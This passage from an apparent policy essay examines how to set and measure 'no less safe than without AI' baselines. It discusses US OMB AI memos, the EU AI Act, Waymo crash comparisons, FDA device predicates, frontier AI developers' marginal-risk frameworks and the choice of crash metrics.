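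The government's personnel office, OPM, used similar reasoning in August 2026, when it told agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports OPM's reasoning that an official who independently reviews the data and the logic gives the decision its own justification. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, replied that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates will still strongly influence who gets the job. OPM's argument holds only if the review is independent, and a call-taker with a few seconds to act can hardly review the data and logic independently.

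### The seven minimum practices

For a high-impact use, an agency must:

1. test the AI before deployment;
2. complete an impact assessment;
3. monitor the AI's performance and any adverse effects;
4. train and assess the people who operate it;
5. provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
6. give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
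7. let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

OMB requires that testing and risk-reduction plans reflect expected real-world outcomes and identify the expected benefits. An agency that cannot see a supplier's code or model may query the system and observe its outputs, or send the supplier test data and obtain the results. OMB does not specify what result a system needs, how many cases to test, or whether the staff who now do the job should take the same test.

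The impact assessment must cover the AI's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the potential impacts, the schedule for reassessment, the costs, and the findings of an independent reviewer. The person who accepts the risk signs at the end.

This list includes a baseline, since the agency must assess the expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes". But the comparison covers costs, customer experience and other positive outcomes, so an agency could satisfy it by showing that people wait less, without estimating whether more of them are harmed. The assessment must also address the impacts "of using or not using AI", which a careful agency might take as a reason to compare harms, but the memo does not require a figure for either case.

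The independent reviewer works for the same agency but not on the system's development. The reviewer records concerns, and the person accepting the risk must see them, but the memo does not prevent that person from signing despite them.

### When an agency must stop, and when it may skip a practice

An agency must "safely discontinue" a high-impact use that does not comply with the minimum practices. This is a real sanction, but it mainly concerns whether the agency carried out the practices. If the control room tested its software, found that serious harms would rise from 60 to 65 a year, and recorded this in a signed assessment, it would still have carried out the testing and assessment practices.

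The memo's opening pages go somewhat further, requiring agencies to have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level" and to stop using it if proper risk mitigation is impossible. These requirements could apply to the control room, but the agency decides what level is appropriate and can do so after seeing the results.

Small, short pilots are exempt from the practices if the chief AI officer certifies them, if people can opt in and out where possible, and if the agency applies the practices where practicable.

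The chief AI officer may also waive a practice for a particular system. One ground is that following the practice "would increase risks to safety or rights overall". For example, if full testing would keep a flood-warning system switched off throughout the flood season, the officer could decide that people would be safer with a less tested system than with none. This ground is the closest the memo comes to the no-less-safe rule, but it compares following a practice with skipping it, and an agency makes that comparison only when it wants an exemption. The other ground is that the practice would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, which could justify a waiver even if risk went up. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it remains valid, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

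### The earlier memo weighed benefits against risks

The waiver wording comes from OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), which the Biden administration issued in March 2024. M-24-10 contained most of the same practices, but it also set criteria for deciding whether to use an AI. Agencies should not use an AI whose benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" its risks. Test results should show that the AI would achieve its benefits and that the agency had sufficiently reduced the risks. An independent reviewer had to check the balance of benefits and risks. Once the AI was in use, the agency had to stop using it if the risks exceeded "an acceptable level" and the agency could not reduce them.

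The 2025 memo has no such test of benefits against risks. It also drops a passage on showing that AI suits a task better than the alternatives. Friedler and Selbst are unsure why OMB deleted it. The new memo is about a third shorter, so OMB may have cut an explanation that agencies no longer needed, or the new administration may have cared less about using AI only where it is clearly superior.

The older test also allowed AI use to lower overall safety. It counted lower costs and shorter waits as benefits, so a control room whose serious harms rose from 60 to 62 could have passed if it answered calls much faster and more cheaply. OMB did not define "meaningfully" or "acceptable". Still, the test gave a reviewer grounds to reject a system that had been through every procedure.

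Agencies originally had until 1 December 2024 to apply the memo, but MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that 206 of the 227 AI uses then flagged as affecting rights or safety received extensions of up to a year. OMB replaced the memo four months after the original deadline.

### What agencies had done by April 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the new memo's practices in place. In their 2025 inventories, they listed more than 3,600 uses of AI and classed 445 as high-impact, according to the Brookings think tank's analysis, *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of the 445 (GovExec, 2026).

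The deadline had some effect. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply, though some did not respond (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). Veterans Affairs completed the risk management entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include software that helps review colonoscopies and breast exams, and it retired four others or returned them to development. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the requirements.

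NASA said its single high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Commerce had not published updated inventories when FedScoop wrote. In the 2025 inventories that Brookings examined, more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. Outsiders can't tell from a blank entry whether the agency followed the practice it covers.

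Some agencies instead removed systems from the high-impact category. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system, and the Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools, general-purpose office assistants, at one of its laboratories. Neither decision looks obviously wrong. The Department of Justice downgraded machine learning that helps FBI field offices sort threats by urgency, which is harder to defend. If that software ranks a real threat too low, an agent may reach it too late, even though a human makes every decision. This was one of 32 downgrades Brookings found when it matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Another 175 uses kept their status, and eight entered the high-impact category.

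Agencies also listed 110 uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that the agencies had decided were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Friedler, who contributed to the 2024 memo while working in the White House, told FedScoop that the "principal basis" wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She thought it would be much easier to determine whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would cover many more systems, including the control room and some trivial uses. The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses, and its inspector general called for better classification in September 2026, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

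### What the published records contain

An agency can carry out every risk management practice and still publish very little about safety. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gives agencies nine risk management questions to answer for each deployed high-impact use. Seven are multiple choice, such as whether the agency has conducted pre-deployment testing and whether the AI has an appropriate fail-safe. In the other two, the agency describes potential impacts and says how it consulted users and the public. There is no field for the test result, the error rate or the level the system had to reach.

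Agencies must also publish compliance plans. The National Archives' plan, NARA (2025), describes the rules for an AI assistant that staff may use. Employees may not enter classified or sensitive data, a person must review every output, and high-impact uses need the chief AI officer's approval. The agency promises "continuous evaluation" of the assistant's performance and accuracy and a formal process for reporting incidents. But this part of the plan does not define an accurate answer, set a tolerable error rate or specify a result that would lead the agency to withdraw the tool. An assistant could therefore meet these commitments whether it is wrong once in 20 answers or once in 200.

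The lack of a safety threshold may not matter much for an office assistant whose work a person checks. Agencies may set stricter measures in documents they do not publish. The Department of Labor uses a form to record how each system meets the high-impact practices, but keeps it in a "secure repository", according to FedScoop.

### The EU AI Act: risk "judged to be acceptable"

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers private companies as well as public bodies. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, must identify the system's risks, reduce them and test the result. The residual risk, both from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable".

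Like the EU's vehicle regulation, Article 9 covers both the risk from each hazard and the total risk, so a provider cannot ignore false alarms just because the control room misses fewer emergencies. But Article 9 does not require the provider to compare the harm with what would happen without the AI, and it does not define "acceptable".

The European Commission's 2021 proposal also required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) called this unworkable in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*. A provider can nearly always run one more test or add one more safeguard, so the requirement sets no clear stopping point.

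Their evidence comes from medical devices. EU law already required manufacturers to reduce device risks as far as possible, and the international risk management standard had treated this much like Britain's "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows for cost. The Commission objected in 2010, and a later European version of the standard excluded economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about where to stop reducing risk. Companies still weighed costs but had a reason to hide it, and some consultants advised them to keep the calculations in a separate document. The current device regulation at least requires that reducing a risk not worsen the balance of benefit and risk, a qualification that the AI proposal omitted.

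Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which added reasonableness and the weighing of costs and benefits. They also wanted regulators and affected people to have a say in what risk is acceptable, because that decision involves value judgements.

The final text of the EU AI Act requires providers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", and Article 9 covers only risks that they can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. Providers therefore need not attempt the impossible. But Article 9 does not mention cost, so it is unclear whether they must adopt a safeguard that is feasible but extremely expensive. The word "reasonably" may allow them to consider cost when deciding which risks to address, though a court could read it more narrowly.

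The Act also requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. It does not set the thresholds itself, so a provider must choose a metric and a threshold before testing, and the system can then fall short of that threshold.

The high-risk duties do not bind providers yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, including software that classifies emergency calls, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027.

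### Can anyone fail a duty without a threshold?

The reasons for leaving the measure to each agency are mostly practical. Friedler and Selbst note that OMB has a single technical office for thousands of uses, and that health officials understand medical AI better than budget officials do. OMB also needs requirements it can check without expertise in every field. For example, it can confirm that an agency has written an assessment but may not be able to tell whether the assessment is right. Friedler and Selbst argue that these limits push a government-wide rule towards requiring procedures rather than outcomes.

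Canada's government tried to achieve more uniformity with a questionnaire. Officials answer questions about the stakes, the technology and how reversible the decisions are. Their answers produce a score, which safeguards can lower. A higher score requires stricter procedures and approval from someone more senior. But the score measures how risky a use looks, not whether people are safer with the system than without it.

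An organization can fail a safety duty that sets no threshold. Agencies fell short of the American memo M-25-21 by missing reviews and leaving entries blank. British employers can fail a duty that contains no number because an inspector or a court can decide that they should have done more. Critics who say that nobody can fail such a duty have a stronger case against M-25-21, which provides no outside judge. The agency that wants the AI also designs the test, appoints the reviewer and accepts the risk, so it can fail on paperwork but will rarely fail on safety unless it chooses to.

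For practical reasons, OMB should not impose one number on both bullfrog detectors and suicide assessments, but those reasons do not justify letting agencies test without setting their own. Before its trial, the control room could specify that the software must cause or miss no more than 60 serious harms per 100,000 calls, which is the rate without the software. OMB could check without medical knowledge that the agency had set this figure before the test and that the result met it. Some agencies would choose lenient figures or count the wrong harms, but doctors and patients could object if agencies published their figures.

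Article 9 is better designed in this respect, because it makes the provider set its threshold before testing. However, the provider may choose a threshold that leaves people less safe than without the AI, and the Act requires it to document its tests for the authorities but not to publish them.

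## Finding the level of safety without the AI

The control room could set its limit at 60 serious harms per 100,000 calls because that figure was given in the example, but a real service has to estimate it. This requires choosing what to compare the AI with, matching the conditions in which the two operate, allowing for unreported harm, and deciding whether to update the figure as the alternative improves. Any of these choices can change the result from a pass to a fail.

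Waymo's robotaxis are the best-documented example, because several groups have compared the same fleet with human drivers and built their baselines differently.

### Choosing the comparator

An AI system's safety should be compared with whatever would realistically happen without it. Suppose an AI telephone line recognises 90% of medical emergencies and an experienced nurse recognises 95%. In a district where nobody answers the phone at night, the AI line is much better than what people have now. But if the health authority would otherwise hire a nurse, the line should be compared with the nurse, who would recognise more emergencies.

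Self-driving cars are usually compared with the average human driver. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in the areas where it operates, including those who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, to measure the effect on the status quo. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) distinguish how people actually drive from how well a person could drive. They consider both comparisons legitimate, but warn that crashing less often than humans does not by itself make a fleet "safe".

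Waymo also tests its software's collision avoidance against a stricter model, a hypothetical driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for such a driver because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. Police may note that a driver who crashed was drunk, but they have no record of the drunk drivers who got home without crashing. For the same reason, it is hard to calculate a crash rate for the best human drivers or for the "careful and competent" driver of British law.

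Professional drivers are another possible baseline. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, a 2024 paper, compared driverless cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo had fewer crashes per million miles than the human drivers, while Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless operations in October 2023, had significantly more. But Waymo had driven only about a million driverless miles in that pilot. Waymo objects to this baseline because no public source gives crashes and mileage for ride-hail drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

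### Matching the operating conditions

The main company study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. Waymo's own safety researchers wrote it and published it in a peer-reviewed journal.

The human baseline combines crashes from state police records with mileage from state estimates. It covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, because Waymo's cars were not carrying passengers on them. It is also weighted by where Waymo drives, so a district with a tenth of Waymo's miles supplies a tenth of the baseline.

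The crash rates for the AI and for human drivers must also use the same unit. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles. Using crashes instead would make the human rate look over 40% lower than it is.

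Location can matter even more. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area around each city, without weighting it by where Waymo drives. The table compares their human injury-crash rates for 2021–2024 with Waymo's latest figures, which run to June 2026. The third column shows the police-reported rate divided by 0.68, Waymo's correction for unreported injury crashes. All figures are per million miles.

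| City | Humans, whole urban area | Same, corrected for unreported crashes | Humans, Waymo's weighted benchmark | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction explains nearly all of the difference between the two baselines. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times as high as the other baseline, probably because Waymo's cars concentrate in the dense city, while the urban area includes quieter suburbs. If so, the weighting is right, because a taxi downtown replaces a human driver there. But the weighting increases the estimated reduction in injury crashes, relative to human drivers, from 64% to 90%.

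Waymo cannot match the human baseline to all of its own driving conditions. For example, crash rates are higher late at night, but the human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the hour. In the sample that Teoh and colleagues studied, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If that is because Waymo's cars drive more at night, the human baseline is too low and the comparison understates their advantage.

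### Correcting for crashes that nobody reported

Until June 2025, a federal order required companies to report almost any contact involving a driverless vehicle, even a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. Human drivers report a smaller share of their crashes. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police.

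Comparing the two sets of reports directly would reverse the conclusion. Teoh and colleagues counted 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars on public roads in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. For human drivers, police recorded 4.06 per million miles. On these raw counts, Waymo's crash rate appears 83% higher than that of human drivers.

Teoh and colleagues read the company's description of each of the 372 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 64. Counting only those gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%).

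The researchers acknowledge that the method is subjective, and many crash descriptions lack detail. They had one check on their judgement. Across all the companies' crashes, the federal data included mentions of police involvement for 68% of those they had coded as reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

Kusano and colleagues worked from the other side and raised the human figure:

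corrected rate = police-reported rate / (1 − share unreported)

Correcting for the 32% of injury crashes that are estimated to go unreported raises the police-reported rate by 47%. The 32% is a national estimate with no confidence interval, and Waymo accepts that under-reporting may differ between cities. In Waymo's latest figures, its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than humans with the correction, and would still have about 74% fewer without it.

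Correcting for unreported crashes matters much more for minor crashes. Waymo's website gives the unreported share of damage-only crashes as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. The first figure would multiply the human crash rate by 2.5 and the second by 3.3. This is a good reason to focus on injuries and airbag deployments. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

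### What the Waymo comparisons found

Kusano and colleagues found significantly lower rates of injury crashes, airbag deployments and serious-injury crashes. The largest reduction was at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles (95% interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment (76% to 98%). Rates of injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and single vehicles were also significantly lower. None of the eleven crash types was significantly worse, although the study could have missed a small increase in a rare type.

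By June 2026, Waymo had logged 271.3 million driverless miles. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than average drivers would have had, and 82% fewer injury crashes. The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against a benchmark of 404, but 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against a benchmark of 169. A cautious car can avoid hitting others more easily than it can avoid being hit. Teoh and colleagues found the same pattern in two-vehicle crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than humans did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, a difference that could be due to chance.

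Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reporting. In a study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims over 3.8 million miles. A later study covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Against human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Swiss Re did this research with Waymo, using data Waymo provided.

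These results leave a large margin for a stricter comparator. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 18% of the average human rate, so sober and attentive drivers would beat it only if their rate were below 18% of the average. The margin is much smaller for all police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues found Waymo's rate only 35% lower than the human rate. Careful drivers would beat Waymo there if their rate were less than 65% of the average. In Austin, Waymo's rate was about 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on very little driving.

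### Criticisms and Waymo's replies

Waymo employees designed the main study, and the company has much to gain from the result. Waymo replies that outsiders can reproduce its figures because it publishes its mileage and identifies the crashes it counts. These disclosures made the IIHS study possible, but Teoh and colleagues still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. They could not calculate a rate for any other company because none published enough mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) needs no mileage because it compares the mix of crash types across all driverless operators. The mix is consistent with Waymo's results for intersections and single-vehicle crashes, but it cannot show whether the total is lower.

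Empty cars are a more substantial problem, because a crash with an empty car has fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues found nobody inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in their comparison. 81% of the crashes with empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with occupied cars. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is a strong reply, since empty seats cannot explain a fall in airbag deployments.

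Another objection is that robotaxis may add traffic. If a Waymo mile carries 18% of the risk of an average human-driven mile, injury crashes fall as long as more than 18% of Waymo's miles replace human driving. Waymo replies that it would have to increase total mileage by more than 80% to cause a net rise in crashes, which it considers unrealistic. That calculation is wrong because even a small fleet would add crashes if every trip were new or replaced a walk. Waymo probably meets the 18% condition, since many of its passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi or driven, but crash records do not show what they would have done.

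The cars' record is also limited to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026). The baseline uses human crashes from the same areas, so the comparison can be fair for those streets, but it gives a regulator little evidence about safety in a snowy city or on a rural road.

### What the data can say about deaths

The data cannot yet show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, but human drivers in the same areas would be expected to have only about one over that distance, and about six over 271 million miles. Waymo says it still lacks the mileage for a statistically significant result, and it does not publish deaths separately.

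The paper counts deaths under "serious injury or worse", a category in which its percentages imply about three crashes against 58 expected. Such a large fall makes fewer deaths likely but does not prove there were fewer, because a machine's rare failures could be deadlier than a human's.

Waymo has also simulated its software in fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. However, replaying human crashes cannot reveal deaths that only a machine would cause.

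### Britain's draft principle on fair comparisons

Principle 10 of the British draft safety principles would turn some of these choices into a rule. Under the Department for Transport's wording, comparisons with human drivers should be representative of "comparable locations and circumstances" and should sufficiently represent drivers in Great Britain "who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". The principle also applies to data derived from human drivers, so it could affect a developer who uses recordings of foreign drivers to show how a careful person behaves.

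Waymo's crash record would meet neither requirement, since it comes from American roads and its baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers. Without separate mileage figures for those drivers, a developer could not easily do better with British data and would probably have to rely on a model of a good driver or on observations of real ones.

The data problems in some British police forces make this harder still, because they mainly affect the local comparisons that principle 10 requires. American records have similar faults. Teoh and colleagues found that many Californian crash records lacked coordinates, so they had to match city and region names to maps. The damage threshold for a police report was $300 in Arizona and $1,000 in California and Texas, so the same minor damage could count against a human driver in Phoenix but not in Los Angeles.

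Comparison is still possible despite these faults, but they are a reason to require more than one baseline. A developer has a much stronger case if its vehicle passes against several defensible baselines than if it passes against only one that the developer chose.

### Frozen and moving baselines

The baseline can be frozen at the level of safety on a fixed date, or it can be updated as the alternative to the AI changes. In September 2025, Waymo was still publishing comparison files with a 2022 human benchmark (Waymo, 2025). Some delay is unavoidable because crash statistics take time to appear.

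A frozen baseline gives developers a stable target, but that target becomes too easy to meet if human driving gets safer. As a rough guide to how quickly this might happen, the insurance figures imply that cars from model years 2018 to 2021 had about 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer bodily injury claims than the average car, so the baseline claim rate should fall as older cars leave the road.

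Over a decade, the difference could decide whether a fleet passes. Suppose Britain meets its target of a 65% cut in road deaths and serious injuries by 2035 without automated vehicles, and people travel as much as before. An automated fleet with half the 2024 casualty rate would easily beat the frozen baseline but would be more dangerous than the human drivers of 2035.

The no-less-safe rule compares safety with the AI to what safety would be now without it, so the baseline needs to be updated over time. A fixed baseline is still useful at approval, when a developer needs to know what level of safety to aim for. A regulator could fix the figure for the approval decision and update it for each later review.

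### When each medical device is compared with the last

A baseline can also get worse, particularly when each new product becomes the standard for the next, as can happen under US medical device rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most moderate-risk devices, including most of those that use AI, through the 510(k) procedure. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, meaning a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and if the technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate and must not raise different questions of safety.

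The predicate may have reached the market through comparison with an older device, which was itself compared with a still older one. Small losses in safety can then add up. If each generation were 5% more harmful than the last, and no study were large enough to detect the difference, the device would be 63% more harmful than the original after ten generations. Diagnostic software could also gain clearance by matching an earlier program, without anyone testing whether patients do better with it than with a doctor alone.

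DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal artificial hip, reached American patients through 510(k) in 2005 without a clinical trial. The company recalled it in 2010 after too many patients needed a second operation. In 2011, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine recommended replacing the procedure for moderate-risk devices, partly because nobody had systematically assessed many of the original predicates for safety and effectiveness. The committee did not conclude that the devices on sale were generally unsafe.

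Defenders of 510(k) argue that most new devices are modest changes to familiar ones. A full clinical trial for every new version would be expensive and delay improvements, while a predicate's record over years of use can be better evidence than a small trial. The FDA can demand performance data, and a manufacturer may not use a predicate that the agency has removed from the market. In 2023 the FDA proposed guidance encouraging manufacturers to choose predicates without unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls.

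These are good arguments for using predicates, but not for relying only on the latest one. France's transport rule is stricter because it requires a reference system to have a good record in service and designers to take account of technical progress. A device regulator could require occasional comparison with the best current treatment, or with care that does not use the device.

### Marginal risk in AI developers' safety frameworks

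Several developers of advanced AI use a different kind of moving baseline. In their safety frameworks (their policies for managing catastrophic risks), they consider a model's "marginal risk", meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing technology, including competitors' models. If a released model already helps someone build a biological weapon, a new model that gives the same amount of help has little or no marginal risk.

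Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve companies' frameworks and found that several measure risk relative to competitors. They warn that this could let standards weaken across companies. If one company releases a slightly more dangerous model and the others treat it as the new baseline, each company can truthfully say that its next release adds little risk, even as the total risk keeps growing.

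A model that is no more capable than its competitors may still add risk because it is cheaper, has weaker safeguards, or remains available after a competitor withdraws its own. An estimate of marginal risk should include these effects, which a comparison of capabilities alone would miss.

The argument for measuring marginal risk is that withholding a model protects nobody if people can already download an equally dangerous one for free. The developer would give up the model's benefits and might lose customers to a less careful company. Measuring marginal risk also fits the no-less-safe rule, because all the older models would still exist without the new one.

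Some conditions can limit how far safety requirements are lowered. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. However, the company would be making that judgement about its own product.

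A fixed limit on total risk would be a stronger safeguard, because a competitor's release could not raise it. Few developers are close to having one. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and Stelling and colleagues found that many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Until developers set such limits, they could at least compare each model's risk with the level on a fixed date as well as with the latest competitor's, so that outsiders could see how much small increases had added up.

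## Choosing which harms to count, and for whom

Every baseline, whether fixed or updated over time, depends on what its author chose to count. Counting crashes differently was enough to reverse the comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers. The choice gets harder when harms differ in severity, or when a system prevents harm to some people but causes it to others.

### Events, severity and weights

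A safety measure combines an event to count, a level of severity, a unit of exposure and a rule for adding up different harms. "Injury crashes per million miles" specifies the event, the severity and the exposure. It adds up harms by counting every injury crash equally, whether the crash causes a sprained wrist or a severed spine.

People can disagree even about which crashes to count. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) imagine a fleet of robotaxis that other drivers rear-end twice as often as they rear-end human-driven cars. The driver behind is blamed each time, so a count of the fleet's at-fault crashes would leave these out, although more people would be getting hurt. Koopman and Widen want a fleet to do better than human drivers on both at-fault crashes and total crashes.

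Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019) say in *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* that there is no standard way to weight severity. To compare accidents on German motorways, they assume that each level of severity is ten times as bad as the one below it, so one fatal accident counts as much as ten with severe injuries.

That assumption can determine which of two systems is rated safer. Suppose fleet A causes 2 deaths and 60 serious injuries over some distance, and fleet B causes 4 deaths and 30 serious injuries. If a death counts as 10 serious injuries, A scores 80 and B scores 70, so B is safer. If a death counts as 20, A scores 100 and B scores 110, so A is safer. The ranking changes at a weight of 15, and crash data can't be used to determine whether 15 is too high or too low. A regulator can avoid choosing a weight by publishing deaths and injuries separately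 until it has to approve one of the fleets.

### Per kilometre, per hour or per trip

The unit of exposure can also reverse a ranking. Here are two invented systems that injure the same number of people in a year:

| | City shuttle | Motorway car |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 12 | 12 |
| Distance | 12 million km | 30 million km |
| Time | 600,000 hours | 400,000 hours |
| Trips | 3 million | 600,000 |
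| Injuries per million km | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Injuries per million hours | 20 | 30 |
| Injuries per million trips | 4 | 20 |

The car is safer per kilometre, and the shuttle is safer per hour and per trip.

For a no-less-safe rule, it usually makes sense to measure harm per unit of something that stays the same when the AI takes over. If software drives the journeys that people used to drive, comparing harm per trip or per kilometre gives the same result. Comparing harm per hour may give a different result if the software drives more slowly than people did.

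Aviation counts accidents per flight because most happen during take-off or landing and the distance flown matters little. Junietz and colleagues put the rate at about one fatal accident per ten million flights. At that rate, someone who takes two flights a year faces about a tenth of the yearly risk of driving on German motorways, and someone who takes twenty faces a risk of the same order as driving.

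None of these rates measures the effect of people changing how they travel. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that robotaxis could be as safe per mile as human drivers and still increase deaths by attracting passengers from public transport, which is far safer than cars. The French rule for trams gives no credit for passengers who switch from cars to trams. To detect either effect, a regulator needs a measure that covers the whole population, such as deaths per million inhabitants across all forms of transport.

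### Lagging and leading measures

A no-less-safe rule exists to prevent deaths and injuries, but these are lagging measures. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) explains that crashes are rare and random, and that crash reports often leave out what the people involved were doing beforehand. Researchers therefore also study near misses, because they can collect enough data in less time. They often draw crashes and near misses as a pyramid, with the few fatal crashes at the top and the many near misses further down.

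In response to the British government's call for evidence on automated vehicles, the leading measures people most often proposed were breaches of traffic rules and near misses, according to the Department for Transport. Others suggested harsh braking, swerving, and how often a remote driver has to step in. Several wanted the law to require companies to report near misses, and some asked the government to define what counts as a near miss.

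Several industry respondents objected that near misses were neither useful nor practical for evaluating automated driving. Another respondent noted that near-miss data for human drivers usually don't exist. This is a problem for a no-less-safe rule, which needs figures for both automated and human driving, though phones and connected cars are starting to supply data on human drivers.

### When a near miss can stand in for an injury

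*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) cites two tests, from earlier research on distracted drivers, for whether another event can stand in for crashes. The event should have similar causes to a crash, and the frequencies of the two should rise and fall together. Hard braking plausibly passes the first test, because drivers often brake hard to avoid a crash.

The researchers, most of them at Google, compared hard braking recorded through Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Hard braking showed up on 18 times as many road segments as crashes did. Segments with more hard braking per mile also had more crashes per mile, after accounting for road type, number of lanes and the presence of ramps. One freeway merge near San Francisco had over 80 crashes in ten years and a hard-braking rate more than 70 times the average for Californian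 freeways.

Hard braking was much more strongly linked to crashes in Virginia than in California. The coefficient on the logarithm of the hard-braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If these are natural logarithms, a road with twice as much hard braking had about 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California. Both results are statistically significant, but the California result would be of little use for predicting injuries.

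The study also compares roads rather than drivers. A badly designed junction makes everyone brake hard and also causes crashes, so the study doesn't show that a driver or program that brakes hard less often on the same road will crash less often. To support that claim, researchers would have to compare different drivers, or different versions of the software, in the same places.

*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) similarly concludes that near-miss measures in general are reliable for ranking how severe situations are, but not for estimating absolute risk. Researchers agree that a very short time to collision is dangerous but have not agreed about longer times, and many encounters with less than 1.5 seconds left end safely. Statisticians can extrapolate from the closest calls to actual crashes, but only with strong assumptions that are hard to verify.

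A near-miss count may show that a fleet is improving, but it can't by itself show that the fleet injures fewer people than human drivers do, because a machine that reacts in a tenth of a second may pass safely through a gap that would be dangerous for a person.

### When developers optimise for the stand-in

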